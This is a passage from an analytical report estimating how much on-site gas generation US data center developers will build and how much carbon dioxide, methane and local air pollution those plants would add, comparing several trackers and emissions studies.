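| Cleanview | October 2026 | US | Same, now tracked machine by machine | More than 100 GW | Nearly 4 GW operating, roughly 4 GW under construction |

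Two of the entries are approximate. Martos says only that Global Energy Monitor's total nearly doubled in six months, which implies a starting figure a little above 95 GW. For October, Thomas says that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

Global Energy Monitor has the broadest definition. It includes plants that are "behind-the-meter or dedicated", so it can count a plant that was proposed mainly for a data center but would deliver its power over the grid. Cleanview counts only behind-the-meter power. Its staff read hundreds of permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases, try to find out which machines each developer is buying, and check progress on satellite images. The two trackers' figures differ especially widely in Texas, where Martos counts 77 GW for data centers and Gulf News gives Cleanview's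 figure as more than 40 GW.

Accounting for other differences narrows the gap slightly. Global Energy Monitor leaves out plants below 50 MW and those already operating. Cleanview's earlier totals included operating plants and some equipment that doesn't run on gas. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026), a study of pollution from the plants, uses a definition close to Cleanview's. It lists 74 planned gas plants connected directly to data centers, including three expansions of existing plants.

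The totals have also grown partly because researchers keep finding older projects. Cleanview's count rose by about 33 GW between February and June, but developers announced only about 26 GW in the first five months of 2026. At least 7 GW must therefore have come from projects that Cleanview had missed or that had grown since it first counted them. BloombergNEF's US total rose by 39 GW between August and November, possibly in part for the same reason.

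The trackers disagree even more about how much is under construction. The share was 9% in Global Energy Monitor's count, nearly 7% in BloombergNEF's in March and about 1% in Cleanview's in June, probably mainly because they define construction differently. Thomas also gives a figure of about 7.8 GW under construction, but that covers whole data center campuses, including some where satellite images showed no generating equipment. A developer can put up the buildings years before the power plant, so the 1.1 GW figure is a better guide to how much on-site power was about to become available.

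### Checking the short-term forecasts

In June 2026, Cleanview forecast that operating capacity would grow from 2 GW to between 2.8 and 3.2 GW by the end of the year. The forecast relied mainly on Meta's two plants in Ohio, an engine plant nearby and a project in New Jersey. By October, operating capacity was already close to 4 GW.

The two figures are reasonably comparable because both measure the capacity of behind-the-meter generators, but Cleanview changed its method between them. In June it followed 59 data centers, and it now records every generating unit at more than 100 gas plants. The new tracker includes a large engine plant at Novva's data center in West Jordan, Utah, which recently began operating with almost no media attention. Some of the increase could therefore be capacity that Cleanview overlooked in June. Even so, developers seem to have built faster than Cleanview expected.

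A separate estimate supports the higher figure. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US data center capacity by the end of 2026. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on this market. Their figure covers only the computers, not cooling or spare generators. Vantage's plant in Virginia has about 1.4 MW of turbines for each megawatt of computers. At that ratio, 3 GW of computers would need about 4.1 GW of generators.

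Cleanview forecast between 5 and 13 GW for the end of 2027. The low figure assumes that many projects are delayed, and the high one that every project with a signed tenant opens on time. Developers need only about 1 GW more to reach the low figure, and they will have about 8 GW if they finish everything that was under construction in October. The high figure now looks out of reach. It included 2.45 GW at Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which Holbrook and colleagues don't expect to reach full power until mid-2028.

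### Does the 30% completion rate apply?

Estimates of how much will be built after 2027 usually start from the completion rate of earlier gas plants. Developers completed 31% of the US gas plants proposed between 2000 and 2023, according to Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?*. The rate was lower in the Southeast (28%) and the West (18%), even though utilities there often have a monopoly and might be expected to finish more of what they propose. Solar and battery projects had lower completion rates, at 14% and 11%.

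If 30% of the 165 GW goes ahead, developers will build about 50 GW. Thomas's estimate for all proposed US gas plants is lower, at 20 to 25%, according to Axios. If that share of the 165 GW goes ahead, they will build 33 to 41 GW.

The historical rate may be too low for on-site plants. Many past projects had to wait for a grid connection and could fail if the grid upgrades cost too much, but an off-grid plant avoids that risk. Its customer may also be willing to pay far more for power than a utility would. Some plants proposed shortly before 2023 may not yet have been finished when Cleanview calculated the rate.

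There are also reasons to think it's too high. Power companies proposed most of the earlier plants, while many of today's backers have never built one. If an on-site plant's data center falls through, the plant may have no way to sell its power. The number of proposals has also grown much faster than the supply of turbines and skilled workers, so developers may complete a smaller share of them. Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* reports that Jigar Shah, a clean energy investor and former government official, has cited both shortages as limits on off-grid gas.

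Recent cancellation figures look much more encouraging for developers. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) used federal data to follow 51.6 GW of fossil fuel capacity planned at the start of 2025. Developers canceled only 1.5 GW of it, or 2.9%, by the end of the year. At that pace, they would cancel about 14% over five years.

But Taylor and Reolfi's group of projects is probably firmer, since developers had reported them to the federal government. A struggling project can also stay listed as planned for years before anyone cancels it. Martos found that the planned start year slipped for roughly 45 GW of gas capacity in the first half of 2026, much more than developers canceled in Taylor and Reolfi's group in all of 2025. So the completion rate could be low even if the cancellation rate is low.

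A better estimate would give each stage of development its own completion rate. In Cleanview's June count, 60% of the capacity had only been announced and 36% had permits. Nobody yet knows the completion rates for on-site plants at each stage, but trying different assumed rates shows how much the estimate depends on them. All three rows assume that everything under construction will be finished and include everything already operating.

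| Share of permitted capacity built | Share of announced capacity built | Share of the whole pipeline built | If applied to 165 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 16% | 26 GW |
| 50% | 10% | 28% | 46 GW |
| 75% | 20% | 43% | 71 GW |

The middle row is close to the historical rate, but there's no strong reason to prefer it to the others. Much depends on how strongly a permit indicates that a project will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found a 560 MW fuel cell project in Texas that got its permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. A standard permit like this confirms that the equipment meets the state's emission rules, but the project may still have no tenant, money or gas supply. A permit that took a year of engineering and public hearings is much better evidence that the developer is serious.

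Some projects will also go ahead at a fraction of their planned size. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generators, but its gas contract can supply only about 750 MW, roughly the capacity of the engines it has ordered. If the campus stopped there, it would still count as a built project, with 86% of its planned capacity missing. The 31% rate appears to be a share of plants. The share of capacity matters more for the gigawatt total, and it will be lower if the largest projects shrink or fail more often than smaller ones.

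### What holds projects up

Financing is often the first obstacle. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of computers costs about $5 billion. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable customer before they finance the plant. Customers want a believable opening date before they sign, and a developer can't offer one without first paying deposits on equipment. A place in the queue for a grid connection used to cost a few million dollars at most, so many developers who could afford to apply for grid power can't afford to build their own plant.

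Fermi America promoted Project Matador, in the Texas Panhandle, as the world's largest private power grid, and its website said construction was under way. In June, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that satellite images had shown no noticeable activity at the site for months, because Fermi had no tenant and so couldn't raise the money to build.

Fermi has since found a tenant. In August, it announced a binding lease with TensorWave, an AI cloud company, for 222 MW from the second half of 2027, which the companies intend to expand to more than 650 MW (Fermi, 2026). Two days later, *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that Fermi had signed a framework agreement for about 2.6 GW of generation at the site. The binding lease would use less than a tenth of that, and the full expansion about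 a quarter. The project is no longer a good example of a plant without a tenant, but Fermi still needs much larger customers.

A project with strong tenants can still have trouble getting fuel. OpenAI and Oracle are behind Project Jupiter, part of OpenAI's Stargate program of giant data centers. Its 2.45 GW plant was supposed to receive gas from a new pipeline in August 2026, but Thomas reports that the state of New Mexico blocked the pipeline. No route had been approved by the end of August, and the pipeline company has moved the date to 1 February 2027.

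Holbrook and colleagues doubt that date too. Meeting it would require faster federal approval than any comparable pipeline on record has received, and they expect the first gas in April or May. The plant also needs an air permit, but the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit proceeding in August and unanimously refused in September to let it resume. The backers have committed so much money that they will probably keep looking for a way to finish the project, but they can't control when it opens.

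Nebius, a cloud company, also had permit trouble in Vineland, New Jersey. It had signed a $17.4 billion deal to supply Microsoft with computing power in nine stages, seven of which depended on a 400 MW gas plant starting up in 2026. By June it was struggling to get an air permit for the plant, and it has since replaced the design with 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells under a ten-year power agreement. Like the backers of Project Jupiter, Nebius changed its equipment but kept gas as the fuel.

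The effect of Governor Abbott's pause on data center approvals in Texas is harder to predict. It could greatly change the national total, because Texas has about two-fifths of the data center gas capacity in Global Energy Monitor's US count, but it applies to data centers seeking a grid connection. Amazon's 7.65 GW plant at GW Ranch would start entirely off the grid, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, and Amazon says it would move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow". For a project like this, the pause may delay the grid connection without delaying the gas plant.

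Developers who need the grid earlier are more exposed to connection delays. Liberty Energy and its partner PowerBridge plan a 2 GW campus in West Texas that would start with just over 300 MW of its own generation in late 2027 and could connect to the grid in 2028. They expected to be part of Batch Zero, a group study that the state's grid operator has since delayed. Lenders may hesitate to finance the other 1.7 GW until they know whether and when the site will get a connection.

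Labor shortages could become more widespread as more projects start at once. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the data center industry will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Installing gas engines requires many electricians, who are also needed to wire the data centers. Building large combined-cycle plants requires specialized welders and boilermakers, and the country has only about 10,200 boilermakers.

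### Signed tenants and equipment orders

The largest technology companies have nevertheless committed to about 25 GW of on-site power, though some of the deals may overlap. Amazon has its 7.65 GW plant in Texas. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW from Chevron. OpenAI and Anthropic have leases covering more than 10 GW, and Google plans nearly 3 GW in Texas and Wyoming.

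That is only about 15% of the US proposals but half of the 50 GW suggested by the historical completion rate. If all of it is built, developers need to build only 18% of the remaining 140 GW to reach 50 GW. These customers can pay for a power plant without depending on a cautious lender, so they don't face the obstacle that stopped Fermi. They could still cut back if AI revenue disappoints, and a plant as large as Amazon's will probably be built in stages.

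Equipment orders suggest that even more could be built. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of binding orders for generators to power AI data centers behind the meter, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. The total excludes what Holbrook and colleagues call "speculative, baseless announcements". It isn't explicitly limited to the US, but most of the orders are probably for US plants, since most of the planned plants are there.

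Martos found that more than half of the data center projects in Global Energy Monitor's count had no named manufacturer, and nearly a quarter had no start year. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that BloombergNEF was tracking 124 GW in July, with only a small share under construction. The roughly 50 GW that BloombergNEF considers speculative would be about two-fifths of the 124 GW.

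An order doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built either. Some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without a site for them, and others have ordered machines for projects that later failed. They can resell their places in the manufacturers' queues, in one case for 16% more than the original price, before other costs. The new buyer is likely to be another data center developer or a utility that needs turbines quickly. Orders are therefore a better guide to how much equipment will be installed than to which projects will go ahead, though some of the machines will end up at ordinary power stations.

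Demand should be high enough to support 50 GW of on-site gas power. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 194 GW of US data centers by 2035. If each 100 MW of demand requires 160 MW of gas plants, including spare generators, 50 GW of plants would supply about 31 GW of data centers, or about a sixth of the forecast total.

Building 50 GW by the end of 2033 would mean adding 6 to 7 GW a year from now on. The whole US power industry added an average of 9.6 GW of gas plants a year over the past two decades, so data centers would need about two-thirds as much again. That would be difficult while utilities are also competing for turbines, but many developers are buying engines and fuel cells, which utilities rarely use.

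About 50 GW is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the US, though anything from 30 to 70 GW is quite possible. Two-thirds of the equipment on order would supply 50 GW. The total would fall well below 30 GW only if some of the world's richest companies abandoned plants they have already signed up for, most likely because demand for AI had fallen or grid connections had become much faster. For it to go well above 70 GW, many developers who still have no tenant would have to find one and obtain equipment they have yet to order.

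## How much carbon dioxide the plants would add

BloombergNEF estimates that the on-site gas plants proposed in the US would emit about 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if developers built them all. That equals nearly a quarter of the US power sector's emissions in 2025. The net increase could be much smaller, depending on how the data centers would otherwise have gotten their power and whether they would have opened at all.

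### From gigawatts to tonnes

A plant's emissions over a year are its capacity multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, its capacity factor and its emissions intensity. Day and Chediak used this method for a Bloomberg News estimate in August 2026, when the tally of proposed US plants stood at 126 GW. They assumed a capacity factor of 60%, an industry average, and the fuel use of a typical single-cycle turbine:

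- 126 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 = about 662 TWh of electricity a year
- 662 TWh × 0.48 million tonnes per TWh = about 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

The plants would emit 318 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the article. Dividing that by the electricity they would generate gives 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh), a figure the article doesn't include. The US power sector emitted 1,485 million tonnes in 2025, so the plants would add 21% to that total. If they ran at full capacity all year, they would emit about 530 million tonnes, or 36% of the 2025 total.

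An intensity of 0.48 tonnes per MWh is reasonable for these machines. Burning gas produces about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of heat. A turbine that turns 38% of the heat into electricity therefore emits about 0.48 tonnes for each MWh it generates, while a combined-cycle plant at 60% efficiency emits 0.30 tonnes. A coal plant typically emits about 1 tonne.

The capacity factor is harder to judge. An off-grid site needs spare generators, so its plant would average only around 60% of its full output even if the data center were always busy. Many data centers use less power than their owners planned for, and a plant at a site that also draws power from the grid could run much less.

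Even the lower estimates are large compared with what data centers emit now. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 52 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 403 of the largest U.S. data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (The Energy Mix, 2026) puts the emissions of the 400 largest above Denmark's. The plants in the Bloomberg News estimate would emit about six times as much as those 403 data centers.

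### Why other totals differ

The Environmental Integrity Project estimated nearly twice the Bloomberg News total. It found that the 74 planned plants in its study, totaling 143 GW, could emit 662 million short tons (about 601 million metric tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year. Where a developer had applied for an air permit, the researchers used the plant's "potential to emit", the most it could emit in a year at its maximum allowed operation. Another 43 projects had not applied by the end of April 2026. For those whose size was known, the researchers calculated emissions by assuming the plants would run at full power all year.

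Dividing the Environmental Integrity Project's total of 601 million tonnes by a full year's output from 143 GW gives 0.48 tonnes per MWh, the same intensity as in the Bloomberg News estimate. Scaling that total down to 126 GW and a 60% capacity factor gives 318 million tonnes. The exact match is partly luck, because the intensities of individual plants in the larger study vary widely. But it means the gap between the two totals comes almost entirely from how many plants they include and how much those plants would run.

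The assumptions can affect the estimate for a single project even more. The largest emitter in the Environmental Integrity Project's list is the Portsmouth Powered Land Project in southern Ohio, a proposed 9.2 GW plant that could emit 48 million tonnes a year, more than New York City. The researchers assumed it would use single-cycle turbines, as they did for every project whose developer had not announced another type. By their figures for combined-cycle plants, the project would emit about 31 million tonnes a year at full power and about 19 million at a 60% capacity factor.

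The permits for 11 gas-powered data center campuses allow more than 129 million tons of emissions a year in total, according to a WIRED tally cited in Particle.news' *U.S. Data Center Boom Drives Rush to On-Site Gas Power*. Actual emissions could be lower, although Particle.news adds that data centers often run near their limits as demand grows. The projects serve companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Thomas, of Cleanview, called the trend "a crazy acceleration of emissions" in Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure*. Most of the 11 campuses are probably in the broader counts too, so their emissions can't be added to the other totals.

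A permit's emissions limit is not always based on a plant running at full power all year. At Adams Fork in West Virginia, a developer plans two power stations of 2,850 MW each, and the Environmental Integrity Project lists potential emissions of about 6.6 million tonnes a year for each one. If each station ran at full power all year, that would be 0.26 tonnes per MWh, less than even the best combined-cycle plant emits. The limits presumably account for some machines standing idle as spares.

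Cleanview's count of 97 GW leads to a lower total. AFP reported, in an article published by eNCA, that those plants would "easily top" 200 million tons a year, even with very conservative assumptions. At 0.48 tonnes per MWh, they would reach 200 million tonnes by running a little under half the time. Those running hours are a cautious assumption, but the estimate also appears to assume, far less cautiously, that developers build all 97 GW.

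Grist cites a much smaller figure from researchers at Cornell University, who found that the data center build-out could add as much as 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. Under Bloomberg News's assumptions, about 17 GW of on-site gas would emit that much in a year. The Cornell estimate covers a few years of growth, while the other totals include every announced plant, many of which could not open until the 2030s.

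Global Energy Monitor's warning about lock-in concerns the plants' lifetime emissions, which depend heavily on whether the plants close once a grid connection is available. At 345 million tonnes a year, the US plants would emit more than 10 billion tonnes in 30 years but only 1.7 billion in five.

### BloombergNEF's 345 million tonnes and 10%

BloombergNEF gives two figures for the US plants that seem to conflict. It puts their annual emissions at 345 million tonnes, but also says they would add the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions. The sector's 2025 total was 1,485 million tonnes, so 10% would be about 149 million tonnes, while 345 million tonnes would be 23%.

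The 345 million tonnes is most likely the gross figure and the 10% the net one. This is an inference from context, since BloombergNEF gives the 10% directly after saying that on-site gas is more emissions-intensive than the grid. It seems less likely that BloombergNEF mistakenly compared the 345 million tonnes with some other national total, since that amount is only about 7% of all US carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

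BloombergNEF's figures are also arithmetically plausible. Its gross figure is 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt, less than the 2.5 million in the August estimate. If the plants emit 0.48 tonnes per MWh, they would generate about 719 TWh a year, a capacity factor of about 50%. A net increase of 149 million tonnes implies that the grid would have emitted 196 million tonnes to supply the same electricity, or 0.27 tonnes per MWh.

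That is cleaner than the US grid today, which averages about 0.37 tonnes per MWh. *Taking Stock 2026*, Rhodium Group's annual energy outlook (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026), projects that US power-sector emissions will fall by 22 to 27% between 2025 and 2030 while demand grows. Its figures imply a grid average of roughly 0.27 tonnes per MWh in 2030, close to the plants' rate. BloombergNEF may therefore have compared the plants with the grid of a few years from now, though other combinations of running hours and efficiency could produce the same 10%.

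If this reading is right, quoting the 10% as the plants' own emissions understates them by more than half, and quoting the 23% as the increase in national emissions overstates it unless none of the data centers would otherwise have used the grid.

### What would have happened without the plants

Estimating the plants' net emissions requires a baseline, an assumption about what would happen if developers did not build them. The table applies six baselines to the same 719 TWh of electricity and 345 million tonnes of gross emissions. The last column assumes developers complete 30% of the capacity, close to the historical completion rate for US gas plants. A negative number means on-site gas would emit less than the alternative.

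| What would have happened instead | Emissions per MWh of the alternative | Net increase if all plants are built | Share of 2025 US power emissions | Net increase if 30% are built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grid power today | 0.37 tonnes | 79 million tonnes | 5% | 24 million tonnes |
| Average grid power around 2030 | 0.27 tonnes | 151 million tonnes | 10% | 45 million tonnes |
| New combined-cycle gas plants on the grid | 0.33 tonnes | 108 million tonnes | 7% | 32 million tonnes |
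| Existing gas and coal plants run more | 0.6 tonnes | −86 million tonnes | −6% | −26 million tonnes |
| Coal plants stay open to supply all the power | 1.0 tonne | −374 million tonnes | −25% | −112 million tonnes |
| No data center | 0 | 345 million tonnes | 23% | 104 million tonnes |

#### Average grid power

How a plant's emissions compare with those of the average grid depends on where the plant is. In *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) compared single-cycle turbines and piston engines with the local grid in seven areas where developers are planning off-grid data centers. Including methane leaks, emissions from the turbines and engines were 36 to 95% higher than the grid's in six of the seven areas. The exception was Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal still generates nearly 60% of the grid's power and emissions were about equal.

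Guidi and colleagues probably overestimated the carbon intensity of the electricity used by the largest US data centers. They put it at 52% above the national average of 0.37 tonnes per MWh, or about 0.56 tonnes. At that level, many data centers would lower their emissions by switching from the grid to their own gas turbines. But the study also found that just under 60% of this electricity came from fossil fuels. To average 0.56 tonnes with that share, the data centers would need to get more than half of their electricity from coal. Some hubs do rely heavily on coal, but it supplies only about 17% of US power.

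#### The plants that would respond

An average emissions rate also includes nuclear plants, dams and wind farms that would produce the same amount of electricity with or without a new data center. The relevant plants are those that would run more or be built because of the extra demand. The nonprofit WattTime calls the emissions from this response the marginal emissions rate, which can be much higher or lower than the average.

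*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate the plants' emissions. It models what would happen if data centers used 14% of US electricity in 2030 instead of 10%. Power companies could add little new capacity by then, so existing gas and coal plants would meet 55 to 85% of the extra demand. Emissions would be roughly 110 to 130 million tonnes higher that year. The extra demand is about 200 TWh, which implies around 0.6 tonnes per additional MWh.

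By that measure, an on-site gas turbine at 0.48 tonnes would be slightly better for the climate than a grid connection in 2030. The comparison best fits the table's last column, because 30% of the on-site plants would generate 216 TWh, about as much as the extra demand in the model. Existing plants could not run enough extra hours to replace the output of all 165 GW.

The advantage would not last. In the same model, if data centers grow faster, they use 18% of US electricity in 2035 instead of 12%, and power-sector emissions are 6 to 13% higher. That implies each extra MWh adds only 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because power companies have time to add solar, wind and more efficient gas plants. These rates are approximate because they come from rounded shares of national generation. They suggest that the climate case for using the grid is weak for the next few years and much stronger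 for a plant that runs into the late 2030s.

#### Coal

A negative net figure in the table depends on coal. In Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand*, Michael Gaffney of Rhodium Group calls the power sector's part in the 2025 increase "completely a story of how the grid is choosing to meet load growth". An analyst quoted in Truthdig's *Data Centers Are Slowing America’s Shift Away From Coal* expects coal to keep declining in the long term, but more slowly because of AI. According to Grist (2026), forecasts may have "a floor" for coal generation until something else can supply power around the clock.

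Delayed coal retirements could supply some of the power that data centers would draw from the grid, but not all of it, because coal plants would have to roughly double their current output to supply 719 TWh more. A mix of coal and new combined-cycle plants is more realistic. If coal supplied 22% of the electricity, the mix would emit about as much carbon dioxide as single-cycle turbines on site. With less coal, grid power would be cleaner.

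#### New gas plants on the grid

The comparison with new grid gas varies less, because both options burn the same fuel. A combined-cycle plant running at 55% efficiency emits 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with 0.48 for the on-site plants, only because it uses less gas. New grid gas is the likely alternative where a utility would otherwise have built a gas plant for the data center.

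#### No data center

If a data center could not have opened without its own plant, all the plant's emissions are additional. Canary Media reports a BloombergNEF projection that the industry will be short of power even if the grid takes on a record 7 GW of new data centers each year and many large technology companies install their own turbines. In a shortage like that, a developer who connects to the grid instead of building a gas plant may only displace another developer from the grid. The supply of power would limit how much computing could be built, so each on-site plant would allow more computing.

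A company that can't build in Texas might build in another state or country, which would also produce emissions. Many data centers would eventually open without on-site gas, but several years later. For those sites, the gross figure applies to the years they would have spent waiting, and a comparison with grid power applies after that.

McClintock and colleagues write that conventional emissions accounting offers "limited help" with choices like these. A company's accounts record the emissions from its plants and from the power it buys, but not how the rest of the system would have responded to a different choice.

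The amount added depends on whether each data center could have opened without its own gas plant. For data centers that would otherwise have used the grid, a reasonable estimate is 5 to 10% of 2025 power-sector emissions if developers built all 181 GW. The estimate would rise toward 23% with the share of data centers that could not open without on-site gas. Because grid power is short, the upper half of that range is more plausible over the next few years than the small difference in efficiency would suggest.

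### Fewer plants, shorter hours and better machines

Developers will probably build much less than 165 GW in the US. The next table shows gross emissions for different amounts of capacity, running hours and efficiency. An intensity of 0.36 tonnes per MWh corresponds to 50% efficiency, which fuel cells and the best piston engines can reach.

| Capacity built | Capacity factor | Tonnes per MWh | Gross emissions a year | Share of 2025 US power emissions |
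|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 GW | 60% | 0.48 | 416 million tonnes | 28% |
| 70 GW | 60% | 0.48 | 177 million tonnes | 12% |
| 50 GW | 60% | 0.48 | 126 million tonnes | 8% |
| 50 GW | 60% | 0.36 | 95 million tonnes | 6% |
| 50 GW | 40% | 0.48 | 84 million tonnes | 6% |
| 50 GW | 40% | 0.36 | 63 million tonnes | 4% |
| 30 GW | 40% | 0.36 | 38 million tonnes | 3% |

Emissions depend most on how much of the planned capacity is built. Building 50 GW instead of 165 GW cuts emissions by about 70%, while lowering the emission rate from 0.48 to 0.36 tonnes per MWh cuts them by a quarter. Even with only 50 GW built, emissions of 126 million tonnes would be more than twice what Guidi and colleagues attributed to the largest existing data centers.

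Developers may not get much of the emissions saving from more efficient machines. Hausfather cites Cleanview data in which single-cycle turbines make up about 46% of the planned equipment, piston engines 34% and fuel cells 14%, with almost no combined-cycle plants. That mix would emit perhaps 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. But developers have identified equipment for only about 30% of the planned capacity, and the rest could include more combined-cycle plants, especially at large sites that won't open until the 2030s.

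Running hours are unlikely to fall as far as the completion rate. The plants most likely to be built have a signed tenant, and a tenant that pays extra to open early will want to use the power. A 40% capacity factor would be more typical of a site that has many spare generators or already gets some of its power from the grid.

### Methane

The figures so far leave out most of the warming caused by gas that escapes before anyone burns it. Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down much sooner, on average after about 12 years. The comparison between the two gases therefore depends on the period. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane causes roughly 80 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide, according to IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. Over 100 years, it causes about 30 times as much.

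A single-cycle turbine at 38% efficiency burns about 172 kilograms of gas per MWh. Hausfather uses a national estimate that 2.3% of the methane produced leaks before it reaches a power plant, which would be about 4 kilograms per MWh. Over 100 years, that methane has the same warming effect as 0.12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which raises the plant's total from 0.48 to 0.60 tonnes per MWh. Over 20 years, it is equivalent to 0.32 tonnes, which brings the total to 0.80.

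For all the US plants, generating 719 TWh a year, that would be about 2.9 million tonnes of methane. Adding it to the 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide gives the equivalent of about 430 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when warming is measured over 100 years, or about 580 million over 20. Both totals describe the same emissions, and the choice between them depends on how much weight someone gives to warming in the next few decades.

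Counting methane also changes which type of machine has the highest emissions. Piston engines usually turn more of their fuel into electricity than small turbines do, so they emit less carbon dioxide per MWh. But some methane passes through an engine's cylinders unburned, which is called methane slip. Hausfather estimates the slip at about 2.8% of the methane going in, using federal reporting factors for the type of engine. With slip and leaks included, engines emit the equivalent of about 740 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with 705 for single-cycle turbines. This helps explain why Martos told Grist that engines generally produce more emissions than other gas machines. The Environmental Integrity Project, however, assumes a lower emissions figure for engines than for single-cycle turbines.

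The grid burns gas too, so methane leaks add to the emissions of both grid power and on-site plants. Hausfather finds that engines and turbines emit 31 to 63% more than average grid power in Texas, the region PJM serves and the US as a whole when counting only carbon dioxide, and 63 to 80% more when methane is included. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants would emit only 7 to 10% more than the US grid average.

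If on-site gas displaces coal, counting leaked methane as well as carbon dioxide makes its climate advantage smaller. Over 20 years, a single-cycle gas plant would lose its whole advantage over coal if about 3.6% of the gas leaked, not counting the methane that coal mines release. Leakage varies widely between gas fields, and many of the proposed plants are close to fields where measurements have found high rates.

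In a widely discussed estimate that gives methane much more weight, Olya Irzak of Frost Methane calculated that 50 GW of new behind-the-meter gas power could add the equivalent of 380 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 18 months, Hausfather reports. That is about 253 million tonnes a year, twice the 126 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the table for 50 GW. Methane leaks alone would double the total only if the leakage rate were high or methane's warming effect were measured over 20 years, so Irzak probably used one of these or assumed that the plants run nearly all the time.

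### Effects on the rest of the power system

US power-sector emissions are likely to fall this decade even though demand is growing. Kolus and colleagues expect wind, solar and battery developers to add 48 to 50 GW a year through 2030, partly because many are hurrying to claim expiring tax credits. The projected 22 to 27% drop in emissions comes to 340 to 410 million tonnes a year, measured from Rhodium's 2025 total of 1,534 million tonnes, which includes other greenhouse gases.

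The projection covers plants on the grid but not behind-the-meter plants. If all the proposed US plants were running, their 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would cancel most or all of the projected drop in emissions. If only 30% were running, they would cancel between a quarter and a third of it.

Adding the on-site plants' emissions to Rhodium's total would give too high a figure, because the model already includes grid power for data centers, whose demand doubles by 2032. Some of that demand would move to the on-site plants, so power stations on the grid would burn less fuel. Developers might also need until 2033 to build even 50 GW, so the on-site plants would offset less of the decline by 2030 than these totals suggest.

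The plants' emissions could be higher relative to the grid's later on. In Kolus and colleagues' three scenarios, power-sector emissions in 2040 are 24 to 48% lower than in 2025, and the grid would emit between about 0.16 and 0.23 tonnes per MWh on average. A single-cycle plant would emit two to three times as much per MWh. In a scenario where fossil fuels stay cheap and clean technology stays expensive, though, the grid also shifts to gas, which generates half of US electricity, and grid emissions rise by 4% between 2030 and 2040.

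Companies could offset part of the increase by paying for new clean power elsewhere. Carter and colleagues say the largest technology companies' clean energy commitments could reduce the extra emissions from data center growth if the companies meet them.

The on-site plants could also affect the grid through gas prices. Generating 719 TWh with single-cycle turbines would take about 17 billion cubic feet of gas a day, nearly a fifth of current US consumption. The Environmental Integrity Project cites a 2024 S&P Global estimate that data centers could add up to 6 billion cubic feet a day by 2030. The larger amount would probably raise gas prices, which would encourage utilities to build more wind and solar power but also to keep coal plants open. In Kolus and colleagues' scenario with expensive gas, 79 GW of coal plants remain in 2040, compared with 34 GW in the one with cheap gas. The estimates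 of the on-site plants' own emissions don't include this effect, which could increase or reduce the total.

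## Air pollution and permits near the plants

Gas turbines and engines release pollutants that harm people who live nearby or downwind, whereas the carbon dioxide they emit has the same effect on the climate wherever the plant is. The amount of these local pollutants depends heavily on the plant's pollution controls. The AI company xAI has used gas turbines at two sites a few miles apart on the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and the available figures suggest a tenfold difference between them in nitrogen oxides emitted per unit of electricity.

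### Pollutants and controls

Nitrogen oxides form when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine, so burning even very pure gas produces them. They irritate the airways and can worsen asthma. In sunlight they react with organic vapors to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, often many miles downwind.

Some nitrogen oxides also turn into fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across. They can pass from the lungs into the blood and raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer. Gas plants emit far fewer of these particles directly than coal plants do. Formaldehyde forms when fuel burns incompletely. It irritates the eyes and throat, and long exposure can cause cancer. Piston engines usually emit more of it than turbines do.

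Operators can reduce nitrogen oxides by mixing the gas and air before they burn, which keeps the flame cooler. Much larger reductions require selective catalytic reduction, which sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. This typically removes about 90% of the nitrogen oxides. A second catalyst can remove most of the carbon monoxide and formaldehyde. Neither catalyst does much to reduce fine particles. Both work poorly until they are hot, so a plant emits more if it starts and stops frequently than if it runs steadily.

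### How an air permit works

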